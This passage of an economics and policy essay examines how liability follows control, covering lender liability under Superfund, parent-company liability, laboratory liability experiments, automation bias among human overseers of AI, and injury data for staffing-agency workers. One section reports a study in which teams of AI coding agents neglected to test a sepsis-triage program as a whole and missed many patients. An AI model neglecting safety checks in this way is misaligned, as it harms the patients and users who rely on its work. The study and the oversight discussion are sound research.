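The 1990 decision only sent the case to trial. In 1993 the trial court held Fleet liable because of what its agents had done at the plant, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993). Fleet might therefore have lost under a narrower test too.

Lenders still took the broader test seriously. *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Chadwell and colleagues, 1991) reported that by 1991 borrowers in many industries found it almost impossible to get a loan without paying for an environmental audit and accepting many conditions. This suggests lenders were watching borrowers more closely. A 1990 petition quoted in Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Managing Lender Liability* (2025) predicted that banks would become more reluctant to lend, even to borrowers without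 obvious environmental problems.

In 1992 the EPA issued a rule protecting lenders, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1994. Congress then wrote protection for lenders into law with the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions*, participation in management no longer includes "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control" a plant's operations. A lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the plant much as a manager would. It may inspect the plant, write environmental conditions into the loan and demand a cleanup without losing its protection.

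The Act therefore stopped penalizing lenders for having influence, but it also protected lenders that never carried out inspections. If Congress had limited the exemption to lenders that carried out reasonable inspections, the Act would have been closer to the third rule in the table.

### What happened to pollution after 1996

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that firms whose lenders gained protection under the 1996 Act cut their investment in pollution-reducing technology by 14.7 percent and polluted more. If the 1990 ruling had mainly driven lenders away from their borrowers' waste, pollution should have fallen instead, because the Act would have drawn lenders back.

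The study uses a difference-in-differences design. Before 1996, lenders faced greater exposure to liability in the Eleventh Circuit than elsewhere, so the Act changed more for lenders there. Bellon compared the change in pollution at plants in the circuit with the change at plants in the rest of the country. If pollution had risen by 12 percent in the circuit and 2 percent elsewhere, Bellon would have attributed the extra 10 points to the Act. This inference is sound only if pollution would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the Act.

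In an earlier version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) matched plants' reports of toxic releases and the EPA's enforcement records with confidential Census data on jobs and production. The sample had 3,400 plants belonging to 1,200 firms between 1992 and 1999, including 250 plants in the Eleventh Circuit. In that version, on-site releases covered by Superfund rose by 13.7 percent at those 250 plants relative to the others. Their chance of breaking hazardous-waste rules in a given year rose by 2.5 percentage points; the average was 11.9 percent.

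Several checks support the view that lenders were responsible:

- Air pollution, which the study treats as outside Superfund liability, did not change. A general boom in manufacturing would probably have raised it too.
- Production did not change significantly, so the plants were not polluting more because they were making more.
- The increase in releases was larger at firms with heavy debts, firms near bankruptcy and firms with existing environmental liabilities, where a lender had the most influence or the most to lose.

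The 2026 version adds evidence that lenders with greater exposure offered loans at less favorable prices, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. These lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, since a borrower that renews sooner has to satisfy the lender more often. Bellon found only small effects on production and employment.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The 2021 version reported a 36.64 percent fall in pollution-reducing changes to production processes, far above the later figure of 14.7 percent for investment. The result for rule-breaking reversed in versions of the analysis that did not account for trends over time. The larger legal change happened in only one circuit, so an unrelated event in the Southeast could have affected the comparison, although Bellon found no unusual shift in 12 measures of state taxes,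 economies and budgets. And if lenders relied on the EPA's 1992 rule until 1994, their exposure in the Eleventh Circuit was lower for part of the "before" period than the design assumes.

The study also provides little evidence of how lenders first reacted to the 1990 ruling, because its data begin two years later. Some may have given up influence in 1990, but the later results suggest that enough lenders kept and used it for their exposure to liability to reduce pollution on balance. They probably kept it because escaping the capacity-to-influence test would have meant giving up loan terms that protected their money, so for them the test worked much like liability by role.

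A 2008 court decision involving the company Apex Oil made some cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, which left less for lenders and other investors when a polluter failed. In *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that after the decision, financially stressed firms with such duties faced tighter credit, did more to prevent pollution and cut the related emissions. Creditors could not avoid this exposure by giving up influence over the firms. But the decision also changed what the firms' owners stood to lose, so pressure from lenders may explain only part of the firms' response.

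Higher loan prices do not always lead to lower emissions. In *Priced Only When It Hurts*, Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026) studied banks that became subject to government stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Those banks began charging polluters more, by about as much as if the borrower's credit rating had dropped one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. This may be because a higher price changes a borrower's conduct only if polluting less would bring the price back down.

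### Why the models of lender liability disagree

Economists argued about lender liability before anyone measured its effects. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that making lenders more liable can increase accidents when the borrower is judgment-proof, because of how liability affects the price of the loan.

Suppose a firm borrows 60 for a project that will earn 110 if there is no accident. An accident would cause harm of 100 and ruin the firm, leaving nothing for the lender. The owner can lower the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent by spending 4 on care. Lenders compete, so they charge just enough to break even.

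If the lender is not liable, it asks a careful owner to repay 66.7, because a 90 percent chance of receiving 66.7 is worth 60. The owner keeps 43.3 if all goes well. Care makes that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth 4.3 to the owner, so the owner spends the 4 that care costs.

If the lender is fully liable, it must also cover a 10 percent chance of owing 100, so it asks for a repayment of 77.8. The owner now keeps only 32.2 if all goes well, and taking care is worth 3.2 to the owner. The owner therefore stops taking care, which doubles the chance of an accident. The lender expects this and raises the repayment to 100.

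The result changes if the lender can see whether the owner is careful. The lender can then set the repayment at 77.8 for a careful owner and 100 for a careless one. A careful owner's expected profit is about 25 after paying for care, compared with 8 for a careless owner. Full liability now gives the owner a stronger reason to take care than no liability does.

In Boyer and Laffont's model in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1994), full liability works well if the bank knows everything about the firm. If the bank cannot see the firm's profits, full liability leads it to lend too little. If it cannot see how careful the firm is, full liability stops too many projects and still leaves too many firms careless. Partial liability can do better, though in some cases the share of liability needed to make the firm careful is so large that the bank will not lend unless the government also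 subsidizes the investment.

Pitchford also favored partial liability, or an equivalent requirement that owners put enough of their own money into the firm. In the example with hidden care, a lender that owed a quarter of the harm would ask for 69.4. Care would be worth slightly more than 4 to the owner, who would still take care.

Lender liability has further side effects in other models. In *Environmental Risks*, a liable bank is more willing to refinance a firm after an accident, which gives the firm less reason to prevent one. *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility* finds that lender liability leads to too little care, and favors requiring firms to cover the harm they may cause with either insurance or a lender's guarantee. A lender that gives such a guarantee has agreed to the risk in advance, so its liability does not depend on how involved it later becomes in the firm.

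Bellon's results fit the models in which lenders can observe or influence care. They are hard to reconcile with Pitchford's warning, especially because the effect was stronger among firms near bankruptcy, whose owners have the least to lose from an accident. But they do not show that full liability is best. Even in the Eleventh Circuit, a lender faced only some chance that a borrower would fail, that the EPA would act and that a court would find the lender's involvement broad enough. So Bellon compared moderate exposure with very little, and Pitchford could accept that moderate exposure helps, as could Boyer and Laffont.

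### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

A parent company usually has more control over a subsidiary than a bank has over a borrower. It can replace the managers, set the budget and close the plant. But it is not normally liable for the subsidiary's debts, and lower courts had disagreed about when Superfund made an exception.

In 1998, the Supreme Court settled when a parent company is directly liable for pollution from a subsidiary's plant, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. At oral argument, the government's lawyer said that liability depended on how the parent had taken part in managing the plant, rather than how it had acted toward the subsidiary. The Court decided that owning and supervising the subsidiary is not enough, and that a parent is directly liable only if it ran the plant's pollution-related operations itself.

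Courts have applied the same distinction outside corporate groups. In *PPG Industries Inc v. United States* (2020), a company wanted the government to share the cost of cleaning up a chromium chemicals plant. The appeals court refused because the government had general wartime influence over the industry but did not control the plant's pollution-related activities.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the Supreme Court's decision as a natural experiment, because it strengthened liability protection for the parents of only some subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to others. As in Bellon's study, the increase appears to have come from firms spending less on reducing pollution, not from producing more.

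The two studies examine legal changes only two years apart, so one change could have distorted the other study's results. Bellon's 2021 version largely rules out that *Bestfoods* distorted its own pollution results, because they also held when the comparison stopped in 1997, the year before that decision. Both studies rely on plants' own reports of their emissions, so their results could be somewhat inaccurate if supervision also affects how honestly plants report.

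The *Bestfoods* result has two possible explanations. Parents may have spent less on pollution control because they expected to pay for less of the damage. Or they may have withdrawn from their subsidiaries' environmental decisions to stay protected, as critics of liability that follows control predict. Either would lead to higher emissions and lower spending. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether parents moved environmental staff and decisions down to their subsidiaries after 1998.

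A parent can also protect itself, without giving up much practical control, by placing more companies between itself and the plant. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study in which each additional corporate layer was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the two natural experiments, because firms may add layers in response to having dirtier plants, or large and complicated firms may tend to own dirtier plants.

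There is much better evidence that exposure to losses changes what lenders and parent companies do than that they give up control to avoid that exposure. This may be partly because pollution and spending are easier to measure than a decision to stay out of a subsidiary's affairs.

### How far a bank resembles a model developer

A bank and an AI developer both supply something a customer needs and can attach conditions to it. A bank can require an environmental audit, and a developer can require spending limits or activity logs before it lets an agent use its model. Both may have more money than the customer whose activity causes the harm. The lender studies therefore give some reason to expect that a developer that bears more of the losses would demand more precautions from deployers.

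The comparison is weaker for stopping a failure that has already begun. Drums of waste build up over months, so a bank has time to send an inspector or refuse to renew a loan, but the purchasing agent in the garden-shop case did its damage in one night. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and incentives may work poorly for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. In the lending models, full liability does worst when the lender cannot see how much care the borrower takes, and a developer may be closer to that lender. A developer can act faster than a bank, though, because it can cut off its model within minutes of learning that something is wrong.

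A bank with millions of dollars at stake can afford to investigate one borrower. The developer in the garden-shop case earns at most $40,000 a year from the retailer, so it could not pay to inspect closely how the retailer uses the agent. It would more likely build in the same safeguards for every customer or raise its price for everyone. A uniform price increase would give a careless deployer no reason to improve.

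Lender liability is most useful when the polluter cannot pay, but many deployers of AI agents can. A developer's liability would matter more if the deployer had little capital or the victims were outsiders.

The parties also differ in how easily they could give up control. The garden-shop contractor would use a pause button only to stop the retailer's agent, so it would probably refuse the button if having one made it liable for $2 million. A developer that runs its model on its own servers needs control over access to bill customers and fix faults, much as a bank needs influence to protect its loan. But it could instead let customers run the model on their own computers, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can no longer switch the model off.

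## Laboratory experiments on liability and supervision

Pollution records show what firms released, but not how much care they took or why. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who bears a loss and then measure how much people spend to prevent it. The stakes are small and most participants are students or online workers, but researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same.

### Paying to protect a stranger

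Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, paired students in Jena, Germany, as an injurer and a victim. The injurer had 40 tokens and the victim had 30 or 50. Six tokens were worth one euro. Each of five rounds carried a 5 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's tokens. The injurer could cut that chance to 1 percent by spending one token. The victim could do nothing, and no other participant could see what the injurer chose.

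The students played the five rounds twice. They all made decisions as injurers and learned their real roles only afterward, which gave the researchers 60 decision-makers for each of three rules:

- Under no liability, the injurer owed nothing.
- Under strict liability, the injurer had to compensate the victim as far as its tokens allowed.
- Under negligence, the injurer had to do so only if it had not paid for safety in the round of the accident.

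A purely selfish injurer would never pay for safety under no liability and would always pay under the other two rules. When the loss is 30 tokens, spending one token on safety saves an injurer an average of 1.2 tokens under strict liability and 1.5 under negligence. The students' behavior differed much less between the rules. The table gives the average share of decisions in which they paid for safety.

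| Rule | Victim had 30 tokens, so the injurer could repay everything | Victim had 50 tokens, so the injurer could not | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% |

Liability raised spending on safety by 16 to 20 percentage points, while the theory predicted an increase of 100 points. At these rates, the chance of an accident in each round would fall from 3 percent to 2.4 percent under strict liability and 2.2 percent under negligence. The difference between strict liability and negligence could be due to chance.

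Under no liability, injurers paid to protect a stranger in half of their decisions. Students who described themselves as selfish were less likely to pay, but under liability they paid about as often as everyone else, so the rules mainly changed their behavior. The share of students who almost never paid fell from 27 percent to 8 percent under strict liability and 10 percent under negligence. Some injurers may still have declined to pay under liability because they had little to gain. With the smaller loss, a strictly liable injurer gained only 0.2 tokens on average by paying for safety, or about three euro cents.

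The injurer's inability to repay a 50-token loss in full made no significant difference. This does not rule out the judgment-proof problem, because the injurer always had at least 35 tokens to lose. In this game, a selfish injurer would stop paying for safety only if it had fewer than 25 tokens under strict liability, or fewer than 20 under negligence. The experiment therefore covers a firm that can pay most of a loss, but not one with almost no assets.

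An earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) found a difference between negligence and strict liability. As Angelova and colleagues describe it, participants under negligence complied steadily for 35 rounds when the required care was set at the efficient level, while those under strict liability spent too much on care at first and too little by the end. Participants chose how much care to take, not just whether to take any, which is closer to a firm's decision about how many people should watch its agents, but no real person lost money in the accidents.

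### Partial liability and worthwhile risks

Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, ran an experiment relevant to the weak form of the proposal, although it measured decisions to cause harm rather than spending on safety. The 196 participants played in groups of four. A harmless action earned a player 6 tokens. A harmful action earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 tokens, depending on a random draw, and cost each of the other three players 4. The harmful action was therefore better for the group than the harmless one only when it earned 20 or 22.

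When the harmful action earned 14 tokens and there was no liability, players chose it 88 percent of the time. When they always had to compensate the others, this fell to about 10 percent under strict liability and 15 percent under negligence. In two further treatments, players who owed compensation had only a 50 percent chance of having to pay it. On average, that costs a player as much as bearing half the loss, and a selfish player would still gain 2 tokens by causing harm. Yet players chose the harmful action only 42 percent of the time under strict liability and 54 percent under negligence.

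Partial liability thus did more than self-interest would predict. Deffains and colleagues estimate that, with no liability, players gave other people's uncompensated losses 28 percent of the weight they gave their own gains. The weight rose to 37 percent under negligence and 50 percent under strict liability. Having to pay seems to have made players care more about others, rather than feel they had bought the right to cause harm.

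Strict liability also made some players too cautious. When the harmful action earned 20 tokens and players always had to pay what they owed, they chose it 83 percent of the time under strict liability and 94 percent under negligence. A strictly liable player would still have earned 2 tokens more by choosing it. An overseer that reacted similarly might pause an AI agent that was worth leaving on.

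### Hiring someone else to take care

*Inter-firm social dilemmas with agency risk* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2020) came closer to the split by separating the person who takes precautions from the person who bears the loss. In the experiment, 184 students played the owners and managers of firms, in groups of four firms. For each firm, someone chose an effort level from 0 to 10, at one experimental dollar per unit. An effort of 0 left a 90 percent chance of an accident, and an effort of 10 cut it to 13 percent. Every accident cost each of the four owners 15 experimental dollars.

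In one treatment, the owners chose the effort themselves. In the others, each owner hired a manager whose effort the owner could not see. An accident cost the manager nothing unless it affected the manager's pay.

| Who chose the effort | Average effort | Choices of zero effort |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 4.44 | 2% |
| Manager with a fixed wage and a possible bonus | 3.17 | 23% |
| Manager whose wage depended on avoiding an accident | 2.87 | 29% |
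| Manager with both a conditional wage and a possible bonus | 3.90 | 10% |

Under the two simpler contracts, managers put in about a third less effort than owners. The combined contract closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference in effort could be due to chance. Accidents, however, were still significantly more common than when owners chose.

This partly supports Coase's argument that the parties can fix the problem by contract. A selfish manager would have chosen an effort of 3 only for a reward of at least 12 for avoiding an accident, and most offers were lower, although owners could have offered more. Promising a large reward was risky because the owner might have to pay it in a round when accidents at the other firms had already wiped out the owner's revenue. With a discretionary bonus, the owner could see how the round turned out before deciding whether to pay.

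Even the owners chose much less effort than 8, the level that would have been best for the group. The other owners bore three-quarters of the harm from each accident, so a person given both control and a share of the loss still left most of the harm out of their calculation.

### Paying people to catch an AI system's mistakes

In these experiments, people can simply buy effort. An overseer of an AI agent also has to notice when something is wrong, and people often trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors if they had to account for their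 overall performance or their accuracy. This result suggests that motivation matters, although having to explain a mistake is different from having to pay for it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers similar evidence. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts doing work like their own. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

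Two 2025 experiments that assigned rewards at random found little benefit from paying for accuracy. In one, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some of the figures contained planted errors. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10 percent. The bonus had no meaningful effect on how many errors they missed or how many correct figures they wrongly rejected.

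A small change in workload mattered more. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. A monitoring firm that makes its staff write a report after every pause might see a similar change. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

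In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants checked whether sentences written by AI were factually accurate. They could double their pay by getting at least 80 percent right. Among people working without AI help, the bonus raised overall accuracy only from 67.3 to 68.9 percent, which could be chance. Their accuracy on sentences that an AI fact-checker had misjudged rose more, from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant. When people could see the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, its mistakes still misled them, with or without the bonus. An earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that larger rewards reduced this kind of overreliance, so the evidence is mixed.

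Both bonuses may have been too weak to change much. A participant with an average chance of winning the first could expect 7.5 pence, and the second required a score well above average. Neither experiment made anyone pay for a mistake. Both experiments also rewarded overall accuracy, so missing an error counted the same as rejecting something correct. The results therefore cannot show whether an overseer who is liable only for missed failures would stop an agent too often.

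If individual rewards do little, the firm that employs the overseers may be a better target. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias has motivational and organizational causes as well as technical ones, and that the deployer controls many of them. For example, a deployer can decide how many alerts each person checks.

### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

AI agents can also supervise one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It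 could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

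The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

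Several ways of organizing the team produced different results:

- Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points.
- Having the project manager write a safety document for the team raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious.
- Doing both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable approach across models.
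- Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole program did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work or report concerns to the project manager.

The coders who were all told they were responsible were also told to fix problems anywhere in the program. The safety lead's advantage therefore seems to have come from being the only one with the job, not just from having permission to act. This somewhat supports choosing a single responsible party, as the strong form of the proposal does.

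But the experiment tested only assigned responsibility. No agent lost anything when its program missed a patient, so the results cannot show what would happen if a firm had to bear the loss. They also do not show that the safety lead struck a better balance, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case at a cost of $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choices as their target and tested only Anthropic's models.

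### What a laboratory leaves out

The largest loss in the Jena experiment was worth about eight euros, and the chance of an accident was always at least 1 in 100. A firm that monitors AI agents may go years without a serious failure and then face one that could bankrupt it. Its staff would have little experience to learn from, and its owners might reasonably doubt that spending on monitoring was achieving anything.

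Laboratory experiments also leave out most of the contracts that determine who bears losses. Cason and colleagues let owners offer wages and bonuses, but nobody in these experiments could negotiate a liability cap, demand an indemnity or buy insurance. Most participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. A monitoring contractor that missed a $2 million failure could lose its other clients, which gives it a reason to take care even if its contract limits what it owes. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm from giving a supervisor only a small share of the losses.

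The participants also could not refuse the power to prevent harm, whereas a firm might refuse it if liability followed control. They could do little to get better at preventing harm, either. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. They could not have learned those rules in response to a bonus offered just before the task. A firm facing a large loss, by contrast, could train its staff, hire specialists or build software that stops an agent automatically.

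## Injury statistics for staffing-agency workers

In the US staffing industry, state law and insurance contracts put most of the cost of a workplace injury on the staffing agency, which is usually not present at the workplace. In the best data on this, agency workers file injury claims about twice as often as permanent workers, but several factors besides insurance could cause the gap.

### Who directs the work and who insures it

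A staffing agency recruits workers, pays their wages and sends them to a host employer, which directs their work. Suppose a warehouse puts an agency worker beside a conveyor belt with a missing guard. The warehouse's supervisor can see the problem, stop the belt and have it repaired. The agency can withdraw its workers, but it may not hear about the missing guard until someone is hurt.

If a conveyor belt crushes a worker's hand, workers' compensation insurance pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, whether or not anyone was careless. In return, workers give up the right to sue their employer for negligence. The staffing agency normally buys the policy because it is the legal employer.

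The worker usually cannot sue the host either. ACC Docket's *Less than Meets the Eye* reports that courts and legislatures in almost every state have extended the agency's protection from suit to its clients. In Illinois, that protection depends mainly on whether the host had the right to direct and control the work, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Protecting Temporary Staffing Workers in Illinois* (2023). An older Wisconsin test also considered whether the host could decide if the work "shall stop or continue." The power to halt work therefore helps the host avoid the loss, which is close to the reverse of making liability follow control.

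Courts have made exceptions. An Iowa court let an agency worker sue a host that had told him in writing that he was not its employee. In 2018 a Wisconsin court let the estate of an agency worker killed in a vehicle accident sue, because nobody had claimed compensation, though the state changed the wording of its law the same year.

A Michigan Supreme Court justice, dissenting in an earlier case, objected that such arrangements offered "two bars for the price of one," because two firms escaped lawsuits but only one paid premiums. The justice argued that legislators had expected every company to have a financial reason to care about safety, because it would face either lawsuits or higher premiums.

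Hosts still have some reasons to prevent injuries. An accident can halt production, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) holds both the host and the staffing agency responsible for agency workers' safety. But CDC's *Protecting Temporary Workers* notes that they are often confused about which of them must do what.

### How experience rating charges the wrong firm

An employer's insurance premium depends on its payroll and on how dangerous its work is. The average in Illinois is $2.23 for every $100 of wages. Insurers then adjust the premium for the employer's past claims, a practice called experience rating. In an example from SI Review, a staffing-industry magazine, an agency whose record is 20 percent worse than average starts with a 20 percent penalty.

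At the average Illinois rate, an agency with a $10 million payroll would pay $223,000 a year. Suppose injuries at one careless host raise the bill by 20 percent, or $44,600. If the host uses 5 percent of the agency's labor and the agency raises its prices evenly for all clients, the host pays only $2,230 of the increase. If the host had employed the workers itself, the claims would have counted against its own record.

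Forst and Bonney (2022) argue in *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing* that this arrangement removes major incentives for a host to provide a safe workplace. The agency could restore them by charging dangerous hosts more or refusing to supply them with workers, as Coase's argument about bargaining suggests. But agency managers in Washington State said that competition for clients limited the conditions they could impose. When Forst and Bonney asked 80 agency staff in Illinois what made safety difficult, the answers included hosts that would not fix a hazard even after an injury and the agency's lack of control over the worksite. Hosts were not asked for their views in either state.

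### Injury rates in Washington, Ohio and Illinois

National injury statistics are little help in measuring injuries to agency workers. The company where an agency worker is placed records the injury in its own log, which does not show that the worker came from an agency. Researchers therefore use workers' compensation claims, which identify the agency as the employer.

Smith, Silverstein and colleagues analyzed 342,540 accepted claims from agency and other workers between January 2003 and June 2006 in *Temporary workers in Washington State* (2010). Agency workers had higher rates of every type of injury, and their rates in construction and manufacturing were about twice those of other workers. The gap was largest for injuries in which an object struck or trapped someone, at 4.9 times other workers' rate in construction and 4.1 times in manufacturing. Injured agency workers missed a median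 of 40 days of work, compared with 27 for other workers. Agency workers' claims still cost less, at least partly because wage benefits depend on a worker's pay.

The gap persisted in later years. *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers* (Foley, 2017) compared Washington claims from 2011 to 2015 for agency and permanent workers in jobs with similar risks. Agency workers filed 2.98 claims involving lost workdays per 100 full-time workers, while permanent workers filed 1.48, according to Safety+Health's *Temp workers file lost-time claims twice as often*. The ratio of agency to permanent claim rates ranged from 0.82 in warehousing to 5.25 in agriculture.

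Washington's figures are unusually useful because employers there report hours worked. Ohio's dataset is much larger but harder to interpret because the state records payroll instead. *Comparative analyses of workers' compensation claims of injury* (Al-Tarawneh, Wurzelbacher and Bertke, 2020) covers over 1.3 million accepted Ohio claims from 2001 to 2013, including 45,046 from agency workers. The median weekly wage of injured agency workers was less than half that of injured permanent workers, and the records do not show why.

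If agency workers earned less than permanent workers because they worked fewer hours, payroll is a fair measure of time at work. If they earned less per hour, each dollar of agency payroll represents more hours, so an injury rate based on payroll is too high. Al-Tarawneh and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two groups' injury rates, agency to permanent, under each assumption.

| Ohio industry group | Ratio if agency workers had fewer hours | Ratio if they had lower hourly pay |
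|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | 13.85 | 4.26 |
| Agriculture | 12.50 | 6.19 |
| Construction | 3.05 | 1.25 |
| Office work | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| Manufacturing | 2.44 | 0.98 |
| Wholesale and retail | 2.04 | 0.94 |
| Services | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| High-risk commercial and service work | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Transportation | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Utilities | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| All industries | 2.29 | 1.06 |

The true ratios probably lie between those in the two columns. In manufacturing, which supplied more than half of the agency workers' claims, the second column assumes that permanent workers earned about 2.5 times as much per hour as agency workers. That gap seems too large, since agency workers in production jobs in Illinois earned about 77 percent of other workers' hourly pay in 2020. If the Illinois gap applied in Ohio, the manufacturing ratio would be about 1.9, close to the overall figure for Washington.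 The extreme ratios for agriculture and mining are less reliable because they are based on only 380 and 175 agency claims.

The two states' findings also differ on some points. Ohio's agency workers had higher injury rates than permanent workers in storage warehouses under either assumption, whereas Washington's had a lower rate in warehousing. In Ohio, serious injuries kept agency workers off the job for a median of 35 days and permanent workers for a median of 34.

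Illinois claims data do not show a higher overall injury rate among agency workers. *Workers' Compensation Filings of Temporary Workers Compared to Direct Hire Workers* (Madigan, Forst and Friedman, 2017) examined claims that employers and workers disputed between 2007 and 2012. Agency workers filed 8,936 of these claims, or 2.9 percent, and made up about 2.8 percent of the state's workforce in 2012. But the study was not designed to compare injury risk. It lacked information on each worker's industry and did not include undisputed claims.

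In Illinois, 0.8 percent of agency workers' claims involved an amputation or the loss of an eye, compared with 0.4 percent of other workers' claims. The difference might reflect more dangerous machinery, poorer protection or differences in which claims reached a dispute. Forst and Bonney report that five of the ten Illinois employers with the most amputations between 2000 and 2007 were staffing agencies, but an agency with workers at hundreds of sites could appear on that list because of its size.

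### Less exposure to hazards, but less preparation

A host that pays little for agency workers' injuries might give them its most dangerous jobs. Foley's team looked for causes of the higher claim rate by interviewing 194 agency workers and 266 permanent workers in Washington who had all been injured badly enough to miss work. It chose permanent workers similar to the agency workers in job type, age, sex and time with the employer.

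| What injured workers reported | Agency workers | Permanent workers |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of falls | 43% | 66% |
| A risk from machinery | 57% | 62% |
| The firm running the site checked their experience | 43% | 65% |
| That firm trained them in safety never or only at the start | 75% | 45% |
| No control over their work schedule | 62% | 51% |
| Close supervision | 65% | 56% |

Agency workers reported significantly less exposure than permanent workers to falls, dust, crowding and biological hazards, and about the same exposure to machinery and chemicals. They were just as likely to have suitable protective equipment. Their clearest disadvantages were in screening, training and control over when they worked.

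These answers suggest that agency workers may get hurt more often because they are less prepared for ordinary hazards, rather than because hosts give them the worst jobs. Hosts also seem to have been able to intervene, since agency workers were somewhat more likely to report close supervision.

The agencies sometimes did not know what work their workers were doing. About a quarter of the agency workers said their duties had changed after they started. Most of these workers did not feel able to refuse, and about half said their agency did not know. If an agency does not know that a worker has moved from packing boxes to driving a forklift, it cannot train the worker for the new job or charge the host for the extra risk.

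However, the interviews do not rule out the possibility that agency workers are given more dangerous jobs. Newcomers may overlook dangers that experienced workers would recognize, especially without training. Agencies' own rules may also explain some of the difference in falls, because the managers Foley consulted said they banned work at great heights.

Interviewing only injured people can also distort the comparison. Suppose trained workers get hurt only at dangerous machines, while untrained agency workers also get hurt at fairly safe ones. Injured agency workers would then report fewer hazards on average, even if both groups had equally dangerous jobs.

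A host that paid for every injury might still decide against training short-term workers, so poor training doesn't prove that the insurance arrangement is at fault either. If a $200 safety course prevents $10 of expected injury costs per week, it pays for itself after 20 weeks, but it prevents only $60 for someone who stays six weeks.

### Getting injured workers back to work in California

The split between agency and host may also affect what happens after an injury. A firm that pays an injured worker's benefits can save money by bringing the worker back early on lighter duties, such as checking invoices. A staffing agency would also benefit from an early return but may have no suitable job to offer, and a host that has one would save little by offering it.

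*How Do Alternative Work Arrangements Affect Income Risk After Workplace Injury?* (Broten, Dworsky and Powell, 2019) linked California workers' compensation claims from 2005 to 2011 with earnings records, and compared agency workers with direct hires doing the same type of work. About a fifth of those counted as agency workers came from professional employer organizations, which act as the legal employer of a client's staff.

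Comparing injured agency workers directly with injured direct hires would be misleading, because agency workers have less steady employment even when they are healthy. Broten and colleagues therefore used a triple-difference design, which also compares serious injuries with minor ones that kept a worker off the job for no more than three days. Suppose that among agency workers, employment falls by 20 percentage points more after a serious injury than after a minor one, and that among direct hires it falls by 16 points more. They would attribute the 4-point difference to agency work.

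In the first three months after the quarter of injury, injured agency workers' employment fell by 7.1 percentage points more than injured direct hires' did. The gap was about 4 points after one year and disappeared after about three. Agency workers' earnings over those three years were 9.1 percent lower than they would have been with a direct employer.

The pattern also appeared among people who had worked in both kinds of job in the two years before their injury. In this group, agency workers' employment initially fell by an extra 4.2 points, and the gap closed within two years. The main result is therefore less likely to simply reflect differences between people who take agency jobs and those who do not.

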